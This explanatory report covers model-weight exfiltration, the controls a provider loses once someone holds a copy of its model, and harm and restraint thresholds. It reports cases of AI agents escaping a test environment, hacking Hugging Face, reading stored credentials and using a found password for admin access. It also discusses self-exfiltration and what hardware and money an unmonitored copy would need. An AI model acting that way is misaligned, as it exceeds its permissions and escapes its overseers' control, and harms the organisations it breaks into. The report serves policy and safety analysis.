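# Model-weight exfiltration and control over AI inference: capability thresholds and how to assess them

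## Model weights, inference and what a provider controls

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, often billions or trillions of them. The weights and the model's code, which is much shorter, are enough to run it. The company that trained the model, its provider, usually keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers use the model over the internet. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the provider's systems, whether by outside attackers, employees or the model itself. A holder, meaning anyone else with a working copy, can run the model without the provider's knowledge or consent.

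Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to stronger security, as Toh and Jain note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). It is less clear whether there is a level of ability at which a provider loses control over a model's use. That depends on what the provider controls to begin with, and why it has that control.

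### Training, inference and copying

A language model is a mathematical function. It takes the text so far, cut into short pieces called tokens, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next:

p = f(x; θ)

Here x is the text, θ (theta) is the full set of weights, and f is the sequence of operations the code specifies, mostly multiplication and addition. Two models with the same f can have completely different capabilities because their weights differ.

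Training sets the weights, θ. The developer starts with more or less random values, runs the function over a very large amount of text, measures how far its predictions are from the actual next tokens, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights so that the model answers questions, uses tools and declines certain requests.

Inference is the use of a trained model, with its weights fixed. The computer calculates probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This doesn't require the training data, the training computers or the people who built the model. Someone who copies the weight file therefore avoids the cost of training, which the developer has already paid, but still needs a good deal of hardware to run a large model.

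A model's weights are a file, whose size is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights (also called parameters), according to the Hindustan Times opinion piece *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*. They would take up 5.6 terabytes in a common format that uses two bytes per weight, or 1.4 terabytes in a compressed version that uses half a byte. Either version would fit on one external hard drive. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, and the copy is exact and can itself be copied.

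*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) distinguishes a model, which includes code and weights, from an AI system, which adds infrastructure such as chips and a user interface. Nearly all of a provider's controls on use are part of the system, so a copy of the model does not include them.

### The provider controls

When a customer uses a hosted model, the request travels from the customer's account to the provider's servers. Software there checks the account and perhaps the prompt, the chips run inference, further software may check the output, and the reply goes back to the customer. The weights stay on the provider's servers throughout. Each of the provider's controls acts somewhere along this path.

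A provider can monitor how its model is used because prompts and answers pass through its machines, where it can scan them and connect one customer's requests over weeks. A copy on someone else's machine sends the provider nothing to scan, so an attacker running one would keep its prompts and answers private. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for download, wanted the same privacy when it investigated a break-in in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it ran the forensic analysis on its own infrastructure with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), so that no attacker data or credentials left its environment.

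Refusal is the control that fits the pattern least well. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had turned to GLM-5.2 because Anthropic's hosted Opus and Fable models declined much of the work on safety grounds. Some refusals come from filters that a provider runs on its own servers, and these are not copied with the weights. Others come from training and are copied with the weights, but the holder of the copy can remove them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which Meta had published, for less than $200 of computing. A provider that hosts its model can notice attempts to get around a refusal and respond to them, but nobody monitors what the holder of a copy does.

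The provider can also limit use by capping the number of requests per hour or restricting certain functions to customers whose identity it has checked. It can enforce these limits because it runs the model and can refuse further requests. Someone who holds a copy of the weights is limited only by their hardware.

Every customer uses the same central copy of the model, so when the provider changes the weights or the filters, everyone has the new version at the next request. The Hindustan Times piece reports that users jailbroke Fable 5 (got past its safeguards) as soon as Anthropic released it. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the US government later lifted its export controls on Fable and on Anthropic's Mythos after the company had added safeguards. If somebody had copied the weights in between, that copy would not have received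 any later fixes, and its holder would have had little reason to want them.

Revoking access means closing one customer's account or cancelling one key while other accounts and keys keep working. Someone with a copy of the weights doesn't need an account or key to run the model, so the provider can't stop them this way.

Finally, the provider can switch the model off for everybody. Fable was unavailable for a time after the Trump administration sent a letter, which worked because there was a single company to send it to. Some members of Congress thought access could be cut off too easily. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, warned that customers would avoid building on American models if access could end without notice. The Hindustan Times piece contrasts Fable with GLM-5.2, which it describes as "downloadable and impossible to recall".

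Toh and Jain list much the same controls and conclude that a developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. That is slightly too strong for refusals built into the weights, since a careless or well-meaning holder may leave them in place, but it holds for the other controls. People also get around the controls on hosted models by jailbreaking them or stealing accounts, but the provider then has a chance to notice and respond, which it doesn't have with a copy.

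Jan Leike, who co-led a team on AI alignment at OpenAI, suggested in 2023 that, as a rule of thumb for the near future, a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's servers. In his view, legal ownership adds little control. If the model runs elsewhere, its owner can contact whoever administers the machines, but they may not answer or cooperate, and the model keeps running in the meantime.

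### How a copy leaves

Weights most often leave a provider's control because the developer publishes them for anyone to download. Because the developer has authorised this, it is not exfiltration, but it has the same effect on the provider's controls. Kembery and colleagues stress that nobody can retract a downloadable model and that a poor decision in one country creates risks in all of them. People also modify the models they download. Toh and Jain point out that many of the millions of models in public repositories are modified versions of a fairly small number of original releases. In November 2026 the chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives, who had no way to recall the files, criticised Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor for building on Chinese open-weight models, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws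 rebuke*.

To steal a model's weights, an outsider has to break into a place where they are kept. A company that serves a model to many customers has to load the weights onto many machines, often in several data centres and sometimes in a partner's. Developers vary greatly in how capable an intruder they could keep out, and the research institute RAND has a five-level scale for this.

An insider can steal model weights without breaking in. In April 2026, US senators wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asking how they manage insider threats and whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes questions to Amazon about how it vets staff and how many Chinese nationals there had privileged access to weights "or weight-adjacent assets".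 Amazon builds models and also rents out computing power. When a laboratory keeps its weights on rented machines, people it never hired may have access to them.

The last route is self-exfiltration, in which the model copies its own weights to a computer outside the provider's control. Leike argued in 2023 that developers should track this as a dangerous capability in its own right, because copies and backups are so easy to make and so hard to find that an escape probably cannot be undone. An escape could happen because the model's aims differ from its developer's, or because someone inside or outside the company instructs the model to escape. A model that can escape would not necessarily try, but the developer's safety would then depend on the model's motives, which are harder to establish than its skills.

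Leike also saw a drawback to better security. Because it makes escape harder, any model that does escape will be more capable and so able to do more harm. He did not expect such a model to stay at the frontier for long, since improving itself would require large numbers of chips and first-rate research skill. He thought it more likely to run a business, possibly a criminal one, to pay for its computing. He did not think this would necessarily be catastrophic.

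When Leike wrote, this was largely conjecture. In 2026 AI agents carried out several of the steps that self-exfiltration would require, though for other purposes. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a test they were taking. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, working on an impossible test task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic found no sign that its models had meant to evade human oversight. Finding credentials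 and moving files out of a company's network are a large part of stealing weights. A thief would also have to move terabytes unnoticed and find somewhere to run the weights, and these incidents give little evidence about whether AI agents could do either.

### Distillation copies no weights

Public debate often confuses exfiltration with distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers so that it reproduces the teacher's abilities, often at much lower cost, as The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* explains. The student has its own weights and possibly a different architecture, and it learns only what the teacher's answers reveal. In July 2026, the White House alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on responses from Fable, which would be distillation.

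A provider keeps much more control when someone distils its hosted model than when someone steals the weights. Distillation requires repeated requests to the model, so the provider can detect the pattern and close the accounts, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information for that purpose. The provider keeps all its controls over the original but has none over the student, which is a separate model. American politicians use the word "theft" for both. The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act concerns the extraction of capabilities by querying a model, so its title could mislead readers into thinking that frontier weights are often stolen.

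### Known thefts

There are many accounts of distillation but few known cases of weight theft, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report from around 1 October 2026. The report covers letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked each company for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to its weights, and for an account of its defences. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

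Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other businesses, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes the attackers as a financially motivated criminal group. The company acknowledged that the intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese summary of the company's bulletin, lists unfinished model weights among the data the intruders accessed. The weights belonged to Fireworks' customers, and none of these reports mentions a frontier laboratory's model. The attackers mainly wanted model access that they could resell. Fireworks cancelled the stolen credentials, but it had no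 similar way to revoke the unfinished weights if the attackers had copied them.

It is hard to judge how reassuring the short list of known cases is, because stealing weights leaves the originals in place, so a victim can miss the theft, and a company that discovers one has commercial reasons to keep quiet. AI companies do treat the danger as real. NDTV reports that Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock market listing that it had delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. Such an expensive delay is good evidence that Anthropic fears theft, but it is not evidence that anyone has succeeded in stealing weights.

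### What a capability threshold could mark

Copying a model works the same way however capable the model is. A provider has no more control over someone who holds a copy of a small model that summarises emails than it would over someone who holds a copy of Fable. If losing control means losing the provider's controls, it happens with the first working copy at any level of ability, so there is no capability threshold to test for.

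How much the loss matters depends on the model's capability. Toh and Jain accept it for weak models, where people can do only limited harm with an unsupervised copy, but object to it at the frontier. Leike argued that the harm from an escaped model depends on its other skills. Khanna's letters express separate fears that a hostile non-state group could use stolen weights to endanger humanity and that China could use them to wipe out the American lead in AI. The first danger depends on what a small group could do with the model, and the second on how far the model surpasses those China already has. Both also depend on whether anyone other than the provider, such as a government or the owner of the machines, could still intervene. Anyone setting a threshold worth testing for would have to specify which of these things it measures, and for which holder of the weights.

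## Three meanings of losing control over a model's use

In AI safety, "loss of control" already means something different from a provider losing control over how people use its model. The International AI Safety Report applies the phrase to AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). If a criminal group steals a model that does whatever the group asks, the provider has lost control of that copy, but neither definition clearly applies because the thieves can still direct it, modify it and shut it down.

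*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found significant differences between these two definitions and proposed a scale instead. As *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains, the scale combines severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) with persistence (how hard its consequences are to interrupt). A severe event that people can still contain is a "bounded" loss of control, and a severe and lasting one is "strict". The same two measures apply to copied weights, as how much harm the holder could do and whether anyone could stop it. A stolen copy of a weak model may be impossible to get back but do almost no harm, and the scale has no name for that combination.

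### Losing the provider's controls

A provider loses control over how a model is used as soon as someone else has a working copy, however capable the model is, and this can happen without a theft. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" for them once the Pentagon has deployed them. According to Newsday, Anthropic also said in the filing that it can't manipulate its model Claude inside classified military networks. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, since it was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The claim is still plausible, because a provider can't see or change what happens on a network it has no connection to. The deployment gave a customer control over Claude's use without making Claude more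 capable.

The loss matters to governments as well as to the provider, because a government can restrain a hosted model through the company that runs it, as happened with Fable. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, relies on this. It would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports. Such an order would not affect a copy running on someone else's machines. To restrain that copy, a government would have to find the holder, the hardware or something else the holder needs.

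### The harm threshold and the restraint threshold

Two further events depend on what the model can do. The harm threshold is the point at which a particular holder could cause catastrophic harm with the copy. The restraint threshold is the point at which no government or other outside body could prevent dangerous use of the copy. Neither name is standard, and people often run the two ideas together, so it helps to write them out. Let

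H(w, h, t, m)

stand for the greatest harm that could result, on purpose or by accident, if holder h used weights w for a period t while outsiders took measures m against it. The holder h comes with a certain amount of hardware, money, skill and materials. Let D be the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic, m₀ the measures in force today, and M the full set of measures that outsiders could realistically take, including today's. Then:

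Harm threshold: H(w, h, t, m₀) ≥ D

Restraint threshold: H(w, h, t, m) ≥ D for every m in M

Because M includes m₀, a copy that crosses the restraint threshold also crosses the harm threshold. The reverse doesn't hold, because a holder may be able to cause a catastrophe under today's rules that a government could still prevent by doing something new, such as seizing the machines. Governments still have a decision to make in that situation, but not once the copy crosses the restraint threshold.

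A test of the model can measure only w, the one term in the formula that describes the weights, so values for the other terms have to come from other sources.

The holder matters because the same model helps some holders more than others. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, give the example of a model that can provide PhD-level help with biological weapons. Such a model might greatly increase what a terrorist group could do but make little difference to a state, which can employ people with PhDs. If the weights are public, the relevant holder is the most dangerous person or group who might download them.

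A longer period can favor either the holder or the defenders. Over two years, a holder can buy more hardware, train the model further and learn to use it well, but may not be able to do any of these in a month. Defenders can also do more in two years, so a longer period enlarges M too.

A model's position relative to a harm threshold can change even if its weights don't. If every company that makes DNA to order started checking its orders for dangerous sequences, some models that had crossed the threshold might fall back below it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the benefits and drawbacks of publishing weights, describes a capability threshold as "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Two equally capable models can call for different release policies if people have different substitutes for them, if defences are more extensive against one than the other, or if one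 would spread faster. *Signals in the Noise* takes a similar view of loss of control in the AI safety sense, treating it as a property of the system in which a model operates, not of the model alone.

Finally, someone has to choose D. Barnett and Scher leave open whether governments should aim to prevent human extinction, billions of deaths or millions of deaths. A model could be well past the threshold for causing millions of deaths but far below the one for extinction.

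A capability threshold is still possible, but whoever sets one has to fix the other terms first. The question "Is this model too dangerous to lose?" can't be answered as it stands. Evaluators can make progress on whether ten people with graduate training in biology and a million dollars could use the model to kill a million people within a year, under present controls on materials, because that question leaves only the weights to test.

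### Where the restraint threshold comes from

The idea of a restraint threshold comes mostly from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Barnett and Scher, who work there, expect AI development to end in human extinction unless it changes course. They want the world to be able to impose a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI systems. They call the technical, legal and institutional means of doing so on demand an "Off Switch".

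Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, including what level of AI proliferation would make an Off Switch infeasible and which evaluation should be used to decide that a model must not spread. They suggest three possible tests. Two are capability levels: a fivefold boost to AI research, and the "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's scale of dangerous abilities. The third is whether the world would be unable to implement an Off Switch if someone open-sourced the model and it proliferated.

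Nobody could run that last test as a benchmark, because it depends on how governments would cope with a model and refers to an institution that doesn't exist. Barnett and Scher list the detailed design of an Off Switch as an open problem, and they expect it to have several levels, so the release of a given model might defeat a weak version and leave a stronger one workable. The test is still a more useful definition than the other two, because it gives a reason for choosing a level of capability. A fivefold boost to AI research is a sensible threshold only if there is some reason to think that governments could still impose a Halt after the spread of a model that gave a threefold boost, but not after the spread of one that gave a fivefold boost.

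The Off Switch is also broader than control over one copy. Governments might fail to stop a single stolen copy and still halt nearly all other AI development. But a widely available model that was good at AI research could make a Halt unworkable, even if nobody could use it to cause a catastrophe directly.

This second possibility is central to a later paper. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development, should they ever want to. He calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any of four criteria:

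- it can cause catastrophic harm directly;
- it can substantially aid the development of systems that cause such harm;
- people could modify it to cause such harm directly;
- people could modify it to aid the development of such systems.

The definition therefore covers any model that can cause the harm or help build something that causes it, and any model that could acquire either ability.

Including modification makes sense for copied weights, because the risk depends on what the holder could turn the model into. But the definition doesn't limit how much modification counts. Someone with enough chips and data could keep training almost any model until it became dangerous, and by then the original weights would have contributed very little. A usable definition would have to cap the effort, for instance at a small fraction of the cost of training an equally dangerous model from scratch. Developers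 might also make modification harder. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists, among the things worth developing, models that nobody can fine-tune to unlock new dangerous capabilities. If such models worked, the two criteria about modification would matter much less.

"Substantially aid" is even vaguer. Barnett says that existing AI systems are not catastrophically dangerous, and his plan would let people keep running them. Yet according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. Someone who counted that as substantial aid towards more dangerous successors would conclude that current models already meet the definition. But a model can write most of a company's code without speeding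 up its research very much, so two careful people could apply Barnett's criteria to the same model and disagree.

Barnett expects control to become much harder once such a model exists. Training a frontier model takes far more chips than running it, so governments could restrain training by watching a fairly small number of large data centres. Restraining inference would require them to watch every cluster able to run the model. If someone released or secretly copied the weights, and the model could run on an unmonitored cluster, he thinks it could become "effectively impossible" to stop people using it. He thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely be small enough to run on such a cluster.

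Barnett also argues that governments should act before anyone trains such a model, because afterwards nobody could prove to a rival state that every copy was gone. This puts his line earlier than the restraint threshold for any particular copy. He is concerned with mutual trust between states as much as physical control, and a government might have every known copy under guard and still fail to convince other governments of it.

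### The argument in premises

With these pieces it is possible to set out the argument that a copied model could put its use beyond anyone's control:

1. The holder can run the copy without the provider.
2. The hardware this takes escapes monitoring.
3. Nobody can recall the copy.
4. The model can cause a catastrophe, or help to build something that can.
5. The holder could not do this without the copy.

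The conclusion is that the copy has given its holder a power to cause catastrophe that nobody can take away.

The fourth premise is the claim about capability. The first three are already true of many small open-weight models, and few people expect those models to cause a catastrophe. If the model can neither cause a catastrophe nor help to build something that can, the provider loses its controls but no catastrophe follows.

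If the holder can't run the copy alone, even the provider's controls are partly intact. RAND researchers, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), write that stolen weights would in some cases, though not all, let a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis suggest making stolen weights harder to use by developing models that run only on specific hardware. A thief would then need that hardware as well as the weights.

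If the hardware can't escape monitoring, a government can find the machines and stop them. The model's use may still cross the harm threshold first, because some harms take less time than an investigation. There is little monitoring at present. Barnett proposes gathering AI chips into monitored data centres, but acknowledges that the tools for checking what the chips are doing are still prototypes. Until somebody builds such a system, the premise that the hardware can escape monitoring holds for a wide range of machines. It could become false later without any change in the model.

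Recalling the stolen copy would end the danger of further misuse, but it would not undo harm already done. Wasil and colleagues doubt that recall is possible. They expect a government to have few options after a theft, so they want most of its preparation to go into prevention.

If someone with a copy of the weights could do the same harm without it, the copy did not cause the loss of control, and better security around the weights would have prevented little. Barnett's four criteria for a catastrophically dangerous model do not include whether people could do the same harm by other means. That suits his purpose of preventing the first such model, because by definition nobody would have another. The criteria are a poor guide to later models, because people may already have access to similar ones.

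Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Monitoring hardware and recalling weights are only two ways to stop someone. The police can arrest the holder, laboratories can refuse to supply materials, and software companies can fix the flaws a model would exploit. Barnett and Scher themselves mention pathogen screening as a defence to have ready in case a model escapes. The argument needs another premise, that none of these measures would be enough. Barnett and Scher are inclined to believe this premise, at least for biological weapons, which they think are much easier to make than to defend against. They offer that as a judgement without trying to demonstrate it, and the premise might be true only of pandemics and not of cyberattacks.

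The premises also affect one another, because greater capability can weaken the restraints as well as increase the harm. A model that is good at AI research could find ways to get the same abilities from less hardware, and Barnett warns that such a model could speed up progress through inference alone. A model capable of autonomous replication (obtaining computing power, copying itself and staying running without human help) would be harder to recall, even if the original holder cooperated.

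If a model is dangerous only because it could help build a dangerous successor, a government may have another chance to intervene. The model's holder would still have to train the successor, and if that took a large cluster, a government that monitored large clusters could prevent it. That chance would disappear if the model's own research reduced the compute needed for training so much that a small, unmonitored cluster was enough.

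### Five cases

One of the three events can happen without the other two. If someone steals a model that can draft emails and do little else, its provider has lost its controls, but the copy crosses neither the harm threshold nor the restraint threshold because there is no dangerous use to prevent. Barnett makes a similar point about models that can replicate on their own, some of which might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. The main risk in calling a model weak is underestimating how much its holder could improve it. Barnett and Scher list as open questions how much a model's dangerous capabilities could increase with further training or with more computing power at inference.

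When a thief takes the weights of a very capable model but can't afford to run them, the provider can no longer decide what happens to the stolen copy. The harm threshold has not yet been crossed for this thief, but the thief could sell the weights or find a partner with a data centre. An assessment should therefore consider the most capable holder the weights could plausibly reach within the period.

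Being able to run a model also doesn't always mean being able to run it at a dangerous scale. Many current models do better when they spend more computation on a problem. Barnett points out that if a model became dangerous only with a very large amount of inference, this might be feasible only on big clusters that were already monitored. The thief could then get ordinary answers from the copy, slowly, but a government could still act against its dangerous uses, provided somebody was actually monitoring those clusters.

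If the thief is a state that already has an equally capable model, the theft adds little to the danger. Read literally, the harm threshold is crossed, because the state could cause a catastrophe with the stolen copy. But it could have caused the same catastrophe with its own model, and other governments were no better able to stop it before the theft. The provider has still lost its controls and perhaps a good deal of money.

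Wasil and colleagues describe a theft with a very different result. In their scenario, an American developer has built a model far more capable than its predecessors and plans to pause development until it has adequate safeguards. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build still more powerful ones. The state might lose control of these new models, or keep control and use them to attack other countries. This theft is dangerous because the state gains abilities it lacked. The two kinds of theft can be hard to tell apart, since a state's own model may match the stolen one overall but lag behind it in the one field that matters.

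In another case, someone shares the weights of a dangerous model with three organisations, and the authorities know which ones. The provider can't switch off their copies. Whether the harm threshold is crossed depends on who the organisations are and what resources they have. The restraint threshold probably isn't crossed, because the authorities can inspect three organisations, bargain with them or seize their machines. Wasil and colleagues write that a response to a theft may require major international coordination with everyone who has the weights. That is imaginable with three holders, but hopeless with thousands. Barnett likewise thinks that authorities might be able to stop weights spreading beyond a limited group, but adds that verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely hard. The restraint threshold could therefore be crossed if one employee took a copy home, without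 any change to the model and without the authorities knowing.

An example of the last case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began when OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment. Many people described this as AI escaping control. The agents acted on other companies' computers, but the models that chose those actions were still running on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could stop them.

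OpenAI took some time to shut the models down. According to its technical report, the agents first reached the internet in this episode on 8 July, and the main intrusion took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. A day later, the company connected the activity to Hugging Face and stopped the tests that were running. By 23 July, it had reported that all work with the family of models mainly responsible was shut down, and it had locked down the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

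OpenAI therefore kept its controls throughout but didn't use them for most of two weeks, because it didn't know it needed to. The case is almost the reverse of the obedient stolen model, which the thieves control and the provider doesn't. OpenAI could shut the model down at any time, but for days nobody was directing it. Under the EU's definition this looks like at least a partial loss of control, since OpenAI had failed to direct its models reliably. We can learn little from it about the harm threshold, because the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

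Transformer warns that a highly capable model that has escaped its test environment could then exfiltrate its own weights. If OpenAI's agents had done this, stopping the tests on 20 July would have left the copy running. OpenAI missed one running version of the model and needed nine days to find every version on its own machines, so it would struggle to find copies on other people's.

A provider's control over its own model may also matter less as other models catch up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities. A developer could not stop an attacker who was running one of those models on rented or private machines. In that case, Hugging Face would have had to rely on its own defences. These were of some use in July, when Hugging Face had already replaced two of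 the stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it about them.

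## The hardware and money needed to run a copied model

A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips to train, according to Barnett, but someone with a copy of the weights could run it on a cluster of only a few. The exact number matters a good deal, because eight chips fit in one machine that a small business could rent by the hour, while eight hundred would fill part of a data centre and be much harder to hide.

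### Memory

AI chips have their own fast memory, and a large model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit there. A holder therefore needs:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Each parameter is commonly stored in 16 bits. Anyone with a copy can round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. The working memory mostly holds intermediate results for the tokens in each conversation, so the chips don't have to recalculate them for every new token. It grows with the length of each conversation and the number of conversations the machine handles at once.

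Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a good example because its developer has published its size. The company released the weights on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for any one token (Mistral, 2026). It is a "mixture of experts" model with 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts. For each token, it uses four of them plus one that is always on. The unused experts still take up memory because the model may use them for the next token.

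The H100, a widely used chip from NVIDIA, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have 640 GB and sixteen have 1,280 GB. This is how the weights of Mistral Large 4 would fit:

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | On 8 H100s | On 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,100 GB | too large | too large |
| 8 | 1,050 GB | too large | fits, 230 GB left |
| 4 | 525 GB | fits, 115 GB left | fits, 755 GB left |

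Mistral also seems to expect its users to have eight chips, since every example in the model's documentation runs on eight, according to news.at. NVIDIA's later H200 has 141 GB of memory, so eight of them could just hold the 8-bit version, with 78 GB to spare.

The 4-bit version is cheaper to run but may be worse at long tasks. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, covers the model's 675-billion-parameter predecessor. It recommends a 4-bit version that performed about as well as the 8-bit one, but reports that its performance drops on inputs longer than about 64,000 tokens. An agent that works for hours on a large body of code can easily build up an input that long, so a holder who wanted such an agent might need sixteen H100s instead of eight. Training takes far more chips. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* states that Mistral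 trained the predecessor on 3,000 H200s, while eight H200s could hold its 8-bit weights with plenty of room left.

### Speed and rent

To produce one token, the chips perform about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter. For Mistral Large 4, that is about 104 billion operations per token, plus some extra work that grows with the length of the conversation. Inactive parameters add no operations, which is why a mixture of experts needs a lot of memory but relatively little computation.

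MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) puts the capacity of sixteen H100s at 15,840 trillion operations a second, or 990 trillion each. Eight of them at full speed would produce about 76,000 tokens a second. Real machines get nowhere near that when they generate text, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. A rough estimate of what a holder would get, and pay, needs several assumptions:

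- the holder runs the 4-bit version on eight H100s;
- the chips achieve 5% of their full speed;
- each chip rents for $2.50 an hour;
- the machine is busy day and night for a year;
- only the tokens the model writes count, not those it reads.

The machine would then generate about 3,800 tokens a second, or 120 billion a year. At $20 an hour, it would cost about $175,000 a year, or roughly $1.46 per million tokens.

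The 5% and the $2.50 are the least certain of these figures. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, warns its customers that rents rise and fall with supply. Mistral itself charges $2.10 per million tokens of output, so buying 120 billion tokens from it would cost about $250,000. This suggests the estimate is probably of the right order, although Mistral may be selling at a profit or a loss. The assumed speed could well be too low for newer hardware. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) cites measurements for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, on the order of 10,000 tokens a second per chip "or lower". The estimate here works out at about 480 per chip, and even at full speed an H100 could manage only about 9,500 with Mistral Large 4. However, agents read far more than they write, and reading takes time on the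 same chips.

Buying the hardware is also feasible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Eight would cost half that, excluding electricity and the rest of the machine. Someone who needs the model for only a week could rent eight for about $3,400.

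### One copy or thousands

A single agent might write 50 tokens a second, so at 3,800 tokens a second, that machine could run about 76 agents at once. Serving many agents together is more efficient because the chips can load a set of weights from memory once and use it for several conversations.

The machine may run out of memory before it reaches 76 agents. Splitting the 115 GB left over among that many would give each only 1.5 GB, and long tasks could need several times that. If each agent needed 5 GB, the machine could run 23. A thousand agents would then need 44 machines with 352 chips in total, which would rent for about $7.7 million a year. If memory were not the limit, 14 machines would be enough, at $2.5 million a year. Either sum is small for a state but large for most criminal groups.

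The original provider has far more capacity than this. Ord, whose argument about the value of stolen weights comes up below, cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. *The finances of AI*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the chip memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A thief with one machine can ask the model almost anything, but can't run millions of copies on a problem at once.

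A holder who does want hundreds of copies could spread them over dozens of small sites, because copies used only for inference don't need to communicate with each other. Machines training the same model, by contrast, must constantly exchange updates to its weights. On two linked machines with two chips each, Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured about a gigabyte a second of traffic between the machines during training and about 10 kilobytes a second during inference. They estimate that a group of 72 chips running inference for a large model would need around 1.4 megabytes a second, which an ordinary office internet connection could carry.

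### The cluster size that MIRI's treaty would allow

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. They chose the limit mainly with training in mind. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which would take 16 H100s about four years at half their full speed. The same chips could run the 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4 immediately, with 230 GB of working memory.

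Scher and colleagues intended people to keep using existing models, so they wouldn't count this as a failure. The problem arises if someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model despite the agreement or before it takes effect. Barnett judges that such a model would "very likely" fit on an unmonitored cluster because frontier models are relatively small. He notes that the weights of the top open models total around one terabyte.

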